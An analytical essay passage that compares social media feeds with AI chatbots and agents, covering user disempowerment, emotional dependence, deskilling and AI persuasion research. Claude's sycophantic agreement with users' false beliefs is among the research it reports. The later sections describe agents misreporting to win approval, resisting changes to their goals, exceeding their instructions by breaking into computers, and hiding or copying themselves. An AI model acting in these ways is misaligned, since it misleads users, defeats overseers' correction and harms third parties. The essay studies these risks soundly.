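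An agent can also make people dependent without holding their attention. Someone who lets an agent handle their bills, appointments and correspondence may talk to it for two minutes a day yet find it very hard to replace. Rewarding agents for correct results encourages this dependence, since people hand more of their affairs to an agent that makes few mistakes.

### What Claude's users asked for

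*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, is the first large-scale study of how real conversations may disempower users. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read and rate the conversations. On a separate test set, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

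The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone. It could distort the user's picture of reality, for example if Claude confirmed a story about government agents stalking them. It could distort their value judgements, for example if they let Claude decide whether their partner was a bad person. It could also distort their actions, for example if they sent a break-up message written by Claude that did not express what they felt. The table gives Anthropic's published rates for conversations with a severe potential for each.

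| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|
| Reality | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If its rate were the same as Claude's, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort reality.

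The falsehoods usually started with users, who brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer. With value judgements and actions too, users mostly asked for what they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and they rarely objected to the answer. One would expect this from a system trained partly on approval, though it differs from the picture of a machine that imposes its will on people.

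A few users went further and treated Claude as their superior. Severe cases occurred in about one conversation in 3,900. Some users called Claude "Master", described themselves as its servant or dog, and asked permission before making everyday decisions. One group of conversations included statements that serving Master was the meaning of the user's life.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds that people will end up serving AI. Some of these conversations were role-play, including sexual role-play. In others, the user demanded to be called "Master", and the classifier had flagged the conversation by mistake. The most common pattern was treating Claude as an expert or mentor. Even a sincere user who asked Claude's permission to go out was not under its power in Pettit's sense, since Claude could not punish them for going out anyway. Obeying Claude also didn't usually advance any goal of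 Claude's. The greater risk is that such a person stops using their own judgement, and that whoever controls the model could take advantage of this.

The study's most important finding for chatbot training comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted on Claude's judgement or words against their own values. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. A company can therefore use ratings to help find messages that users regret sending, but not to detect false beliefs they still hold.

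If Anthropic trained Claude directly on these ratings, it would reward some of the riskiest conversations. Its reward model seems to filter out part of this bias. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. Selecting from more replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much, so the reward model neither favoured nor discouraged them.

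The study mostly measures what could have happened to people, because the researchers saw only single conversations and not the rest of users' lives. They found signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in about 1 conversation in 2,100, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. They found no such signs for value judgements. The true figures could be higher, because people don't usually come back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. They could also be lower, because a model rated the conversations and was sometimes wrong.

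The results also cover only one company's product, and Claude's users may differ from other people. Those who press the rating buttons are an unusual group even among Claude's users. In their conversations, the share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest topics. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

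### Emotional dependence

Conversations alone can't show whether a chatbot makes people need it. Kirk's experiment comes closer to showing this, because it varied the chatbot's behaviour and followed the same people for a month. The researchers adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned the 2,028 adults to these versions and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some discussed personal and emotional topics, and others British politics.

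In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, out of 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warmer versions more helpful. Yet they felt more attached to the warmer versions, scoring about 6 points higher on a measure of how sad they were when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Psychologists call this pattern a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which in severe forms is typical of addiction.

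This is experimental evidence of a preference shift, since people were randomly assigned to warm chatbots. But the shift was modest. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and feeling sad about that is much milder than being unable to cope. Four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to people's mental or social health. The moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the very warm ones, so a company could not increase attachment indefinitely by making its chatbot more affectionate.

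The experiment also helps explain how ratings can mislead a company. Someone who rates a warm chatbot after one conversation will overestimate how much they will like it a month later, so a company that trains on those ratings will make its chatbot warmer than its long-term users would choose.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by researchers including some from OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. Neither the text or voice format nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse off on these measures, but people who were already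 struggling may have used it more.

The same problem affects the best-known study of companion apps, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026). The study surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

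In one survey, users who relied on chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves, although heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being. People with few close friends or relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and the survey found no sign that this made up for the lack of human company. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a vicious circle in which chatbot companions make isolated people lonelier. That is possible, but a survey taken at a single point in time can't show it, since people may seek out these companions because they are already unhappy.

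In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), largely the same team followed up Character.AI users about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship at the follow-up. Those who kept up heavy use spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The effect the researchers attribute to sustained use is small, at 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations.

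The second survey still doesn't show which came first, because it measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once. Someone might have turned to a chatbot after losing touch with friends. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants took part again, mostly because the others had left the recruitment website. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using the chatbots, which suggests that many users can leave.

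*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, published in *Psychological Science*. Lonely adults in four English-speaking countries were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so may have made them lonelier over time. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study, led by Aalto University in Finland, which found that companions gave comfort in the short term but could draw people away from important relationships.

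Some people describe themselves as addicted to chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found three patterns in such accounts. Some people lose themselves in role-play, some become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and some can't stop asking it questions. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that the habit was affecting their daily lives and that chatbot design may be partly to blame. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes that psychiatrists treat such use as a possible behavioural addiction, like gambling.

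The research behind such a diagnosis is still at an early stage. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review in *Frontiers in Psychology*, found the field fragmented and called for clearer definitions, questionnaires designed for AI, and more experiments and long-term studies. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, many existing questionnaires adapt questions about addiction to social media or smartphones, and some may fail to distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. For example, an accountant who says she would struggle to get through the week without a chatbot may crave using it, or she may need it to finish her clients' tax returns on time.

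The studies so far don't show how common chatbot addiction is, or whether it should be called addiction. But a person can depend on a chatbot without being addicted. In the Claude study, about one conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance, such as users asking whether to shower or eat first. Average effects may also hide large differences between people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, found that the same systems intensified whatever emotional state each person was already in, which helped some and harmed others.

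### Lost skill

Practical dependence grows if people lose the ability to do without the tool, and some evidence suggests this can happen quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

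*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more of the practice problems, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, largely avoided the harm.

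Neither effect requires a reward for engagement or flattery. The AI in the Polish clinics only marked possible growths on a screen, and the students' chatbot did what they asked. So a company could remove every incentive to hold people's attention and still sell a product that leaves them less able to manage without it.

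## Where the comparison with social media holds and where it breaks

The loss of skill that AI can cause has no close parallel in social media, because feeds don't do tasks such as homework for people. Other parts of the argument carry over better. The history of feeds is evidence about AI to the extent that AI shares the features that caused the problems with feeds.

### What makes an analogy good

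In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as an example of an argument with very weak support. Nobody had shown that moons or rotation produce life. According to the philosopher Mary Hesse, the features that two cases share in a good analogy must help to cause the effect in the familiar case, and the new case must not lack anything essential to causing it.

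Courts reason in a similar way. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords made a manufacturer pay a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Judges later applied the same principle to a firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse, but not to the case of a workman injured by a faulty crane. A crane is much more like a lift than ginger beer is, but the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects, while the customer could not look inside the bottle.

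Whether an analogy is strong enough also depends on what it is meant to prove. Reid concluded only that life on other planets was "not unreasonable", which is easier to support than the claim that it exists. Similarly, the history of social media might be a good reason to investigate chatbots early but a poor reason to expect people to end up serving AI.

Social media feeds change what people see because a score based on engagement determines what hundreds of millions of people look at every day, and few of them know how it works. The comparison holds for an AI product to the extent that the same causes are present. The fact that both are apps that grew quickly is only weak evidence that they affect people in the same way.

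### The two side by side

The table compares feeds with chatbots and agents. The last column gives the direction in which each difference points.

| Feature | Feeds | Chatbots and agents | Effect on the worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a reward | Predicted engagement | A mixture of ratings, correct results and written rules | Mostly reduces it |
| Content | Chosen from other people's posts | Written by the system | Increases it |
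| Contact with the user | One-way display | Conversation | Increases it |
| Planning horizon | Usually one step | Many steps, for agents | Increases it |
| Ability to act | Orders posts on a screen | Agents can send messages, run programs and spend money | Increases it |
| Ease of exit | Easy for most readers, hard for people who need the audience | Easy for simple questions, hard after handing over many tasks | Could go either way |
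| Network effects | Strong | Weak so far | Reduces it |
| Who gains | The platform and its advertisers | The developer and paying customers, sometimes advertisers | Mostly reduces it |

### Differences that make AI less worrying

A social media feed's algorithm is rewarded for keeping people looking, whether or not that does them any good. Much of the AI that companies sell has to do a job. If a firm's AI gets the invoices wrong, somebody will probably notice by the end of the month, and the firm can stop paying for it. The developer therefore has a direct reason to make AI that helps customers achieve their own goals. This difference from feeds is greatest for work that people can check and smallest for companion apps and free chatbots with advertisements, which have some of the same incentives as feeds.

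But the firm's interests can differ from those of the people its AI deals with. An insurer might be happy with a system that wrongly rejects claims, as long as few policyholders appeal. Charging for an AI therefore protects people from the developer's incentives only if the people affected are the ones paying for it.

AI products also have weaker network effects, meaning they don't become much more useful to each person as others join. Suppose a woman values her social network at $1 a month for each of her 50 friends there. A rival network has a feed worth $10 a month more to her, but only five of those friends use it. If she moved alone, she would gain $10 a month and lose $45. If all her friends moved too, she would gain the full $10, but she can't arrange that by herself. A chatbot worth $10 a month more to her, by contrast, is worth switching to even if none of her friends use it.

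By Emerson's rule, a company has less power over its users when they can easily switch to a good rival. But being able to switch doesn't protect people from influence they enjoy. If one chatbot criticises a bad business plan and another praises it, someone who can switch in a minute may well switch to the one that praises it.

Switching also gets harder as people hand over more of their affairs to an AI, and network effects could appear later. If banks and airlines agreed to deal only with agents from two or three large companies, people with other agents would be at a disadvantage. That hasn't happened, but it would remove one of the clearest advantages AI has over social media.

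### Differences that make AI more worrying

A feed can affect the world only through its users. It can show someone a hotel, but they have to book it. An agent asked to arrange a trip can choose the hotel and pay for it, and the user may never hear about three cheaper ones nearby. The weak effects of feeds on opinion therefore don't reassure us much about agents, which can change what happens to people without changing their minds. If the company behind an agent favoured hotels that paid it a commission, users would find this hard to notice and even harder to contest.

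Agents also plan further ahead than feeds. Most feeds score one post at a time, which weakens Russell's account of what they have done. Developers train agents on tasks with many steps, so an agent gets credit for early actions that help later. The reward is usually for finishing the task, so an agent that repairs software gains nothing by changing anyone's taste in videos. But many tasks involve people. An agent rewarded when a manager approves a month's work could learn that managers ask fewer questions after several reassuring reports. That would be Russell's mechanism with approval in place of clicks. It follows from how the training works, but only an experiment could show whether it happens in practice.

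A feed doesn't try to stop engineers from changing its formula, but an agent with a goal might have a reason to resist changes, as Russell's coffee robot did. During 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions and in some cases broke into other organisations' computers, which no feed has done.

The remaining differences are about persuasion. A feed can only show people what somebody has already posted. If nobody has written the argument that would persuade a particular retired nurse, the feed can't show it to her. A chatbot can ask what her objection is and write an answer to it. One would expect this to make chatbots more persuasive than feeds, and increasingly so as the models improve.

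### Does greater capability bring greater influence?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the largest test so far. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes on average with an AI that had been told to argue for one side of the issue, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues and used 19 language models, ranging from very small ones to some of the most advanced of early 2025.

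Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. How a developer trained the model afterwards could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, getting that improvement from size alone would take about 160 times as much computing power.

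The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the AI generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected one. This made the open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive. One small open model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need the largest model or its maker's permission.

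Tailoring arguments to the individual made surprisingly little difference. Giving the AI details such as a person's existing opinions, age and party added 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had found a larger effect. In their experiment, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, gender, politics and a few other facts, the odds that the opponent moved toward its position were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

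The two results may be compatible. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't win by supplying a lot of information, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more. Their estimate is also much less precise, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%, because only about 150 people debated the version with personal details. The larger study is the better guide to long conversations.

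AI seems to be more persuasive in conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, chatting with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The advantage of conversation may depend on how much the AI says.

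The amount of information a model gave was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and each additional checkable claim went with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Many of these claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason the models persuaded people.

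The researchers estimate that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments didn't show whether AI was more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They recruited ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and seeing what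 it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

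The AI's lead came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Greater capability therefore brought greater influence, but the experiment gives no evidence that AI has discovered a secret of human psychology. At the same writing speed, AI was about as persuasive as a very good debater. Its advantage from writing more is probably limited by how fast people can read. Inaccuracy is a more serious problem, because people whose persuaders made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to.

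Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which David Rand and colleagues had a chatbot argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100 and note that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The effect was more than 10 points in a similar experiment on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, a subject people had probably thought about much less than Trump.

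### Getting people to act

People's actions matter more than their opinions to the question of whether they would serve AI. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to the persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

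Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The most effective strategy let the AI combine all the others, for example by helping people plan when they would act or building up from small commitments. Most of the extra signatures came from people who had already supported the cause, so the AI mainly got people to act on opinions they already held. This is less alarming than turning them against their own views, but it could still be very useful to someone who wanted a movement of devoted followers.

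AI also raised more money than professionals. In the contest with expert persuaders, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by about 21 pence. These are small donations to a good cause, so they don't show that a chatbot could persuade someone to hand over their savings or work for it every evening.

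### How long the effects last

The persuasive effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 study in *Science*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The contest with experts had a longer follow-up. Among the 2,782 people who answered again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. They did not preregister this follow-up, meaning they did not file a public plan for it beforehand.

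For someone who uses a chatbot every day, it may not matter much that the effect of one conversation fades, because another soon follows. The effects of repeated conversations could add up, or people could get used to the arguments and stop responding to them. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question. The effect of X's algorithm on opinions seemed to level off within weeks, which is a reason not to estimate the effect of a year of daily conversations by multiplying the effect of one by 365.

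The experiments probably overstate what would happen outside them. The researchers paid people for their attention, and nobody argued for the other side. Rand's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, though it isn't obvious which way this affected the results. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive if they thought it was politically biased. Distrust therefore gives people some protection. Knowing that a machine wrote a message may not protect them, since labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive.

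The researchers instructed the chatbots to change people's opinions, while X's algorithm was designed only to increase engagement, so it would also be misleading to conclude from these figures that chatbots are many times more powerful than feeds. A fairer comparison would measure how people's opinions change through ordinary use of a chatbot that has no instructions to persuade them.

So far, then, greater capability does make AI more influential in single conversations. But much of the improvement in persuasion came from how people trained and instructed the models. This gives developers and their customers more influence, whether or not the AI has any aims. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in an election could use the best AI, its maker could favor one side by deciding which positions it will argue for.

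### Three views of the comparison

Belli thinks chatbots are repeating the history of social media, and his comparison is strongest when it concerns the companies' conduct. Social media companies voluntarily gave outside researchers access to data, then withdrew much of it. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. AI companies now choose their own safety tests and report the results themselves. Belli says that even the main laws in Europe and California rely mostly on companies' own assessments. He would prefer something closer to food regulation, where the law defines what is safe and public inspectors check compliance.

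This analogy passes Hesse's test because the cause is the same in both cases. Any company that controls the evidence about its product can hide problems with it. One difference between feeds and chatbots strengthens Belli's case. Researchers can study a feed by collecting the public posts it shows, but only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. Outsiders cannot inspect it, just as the customer could not inspect the ginger beer in the bottle.

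Remedies for social media won't always work for chatbots, even when the problem is the same. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many of the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states copy measures that don't work for social media, such as age checks and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against harms that researchers have documented. Some remedies, such as a legal requirement to offer a chronological feed, can't be applied to chatbots at all because chatbots have no posts to put in order.

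Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Calling AI "normal" doesn't imply that its effects will be small or easy to foresee. Cars and social media changed society in ways that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, because the changes depended on how people used it. AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers too. On this view, the history of social media is a reason to expect surprises from AI and prepare for them, but not to expect any particular outcome, such as people serving it.

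They also argue that a more capable AI doesn't automatically have more effect on society. People have to build products with it and organisations have to adopt them, so there are many points at which someone can intervene. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that greater intelligence leads directly to domination. It is less reassuring if competition pushes everyone to adopt AI faster than they would like, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because people may then have strong reasons not to intervene.

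Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The contest with expert persuaders makes the prediction seem less likely to hold, because AI beat trained people at the closest tasks researchers have tested. It doesn't refute the prediction, though, since giving part of a £1 bonus to charity is hardly against anyone's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to exchange messages with voters, though that doesn't show that they changed any election results.

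Others think that any comparison with familiar technology understates the danger. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that a feed has no aims of its own, so it doesn't resist being changed. By Bier's account, X's engineers got rid of most ragebait by changing a weight in the formula. An AI that had goals and understood what the engineers were planning might hide its behaviour or copy itself elsewhere, a problem that never arose with feeds.

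If this is right, social media is a poor guide to the worst outcomes and can't be evidence for them, because by Hesse's standard a feed lacks the feature that is supposed to produce the danger. Someone who fears an AI with its own aims has to argue instead from how agents behave and how developers train them.
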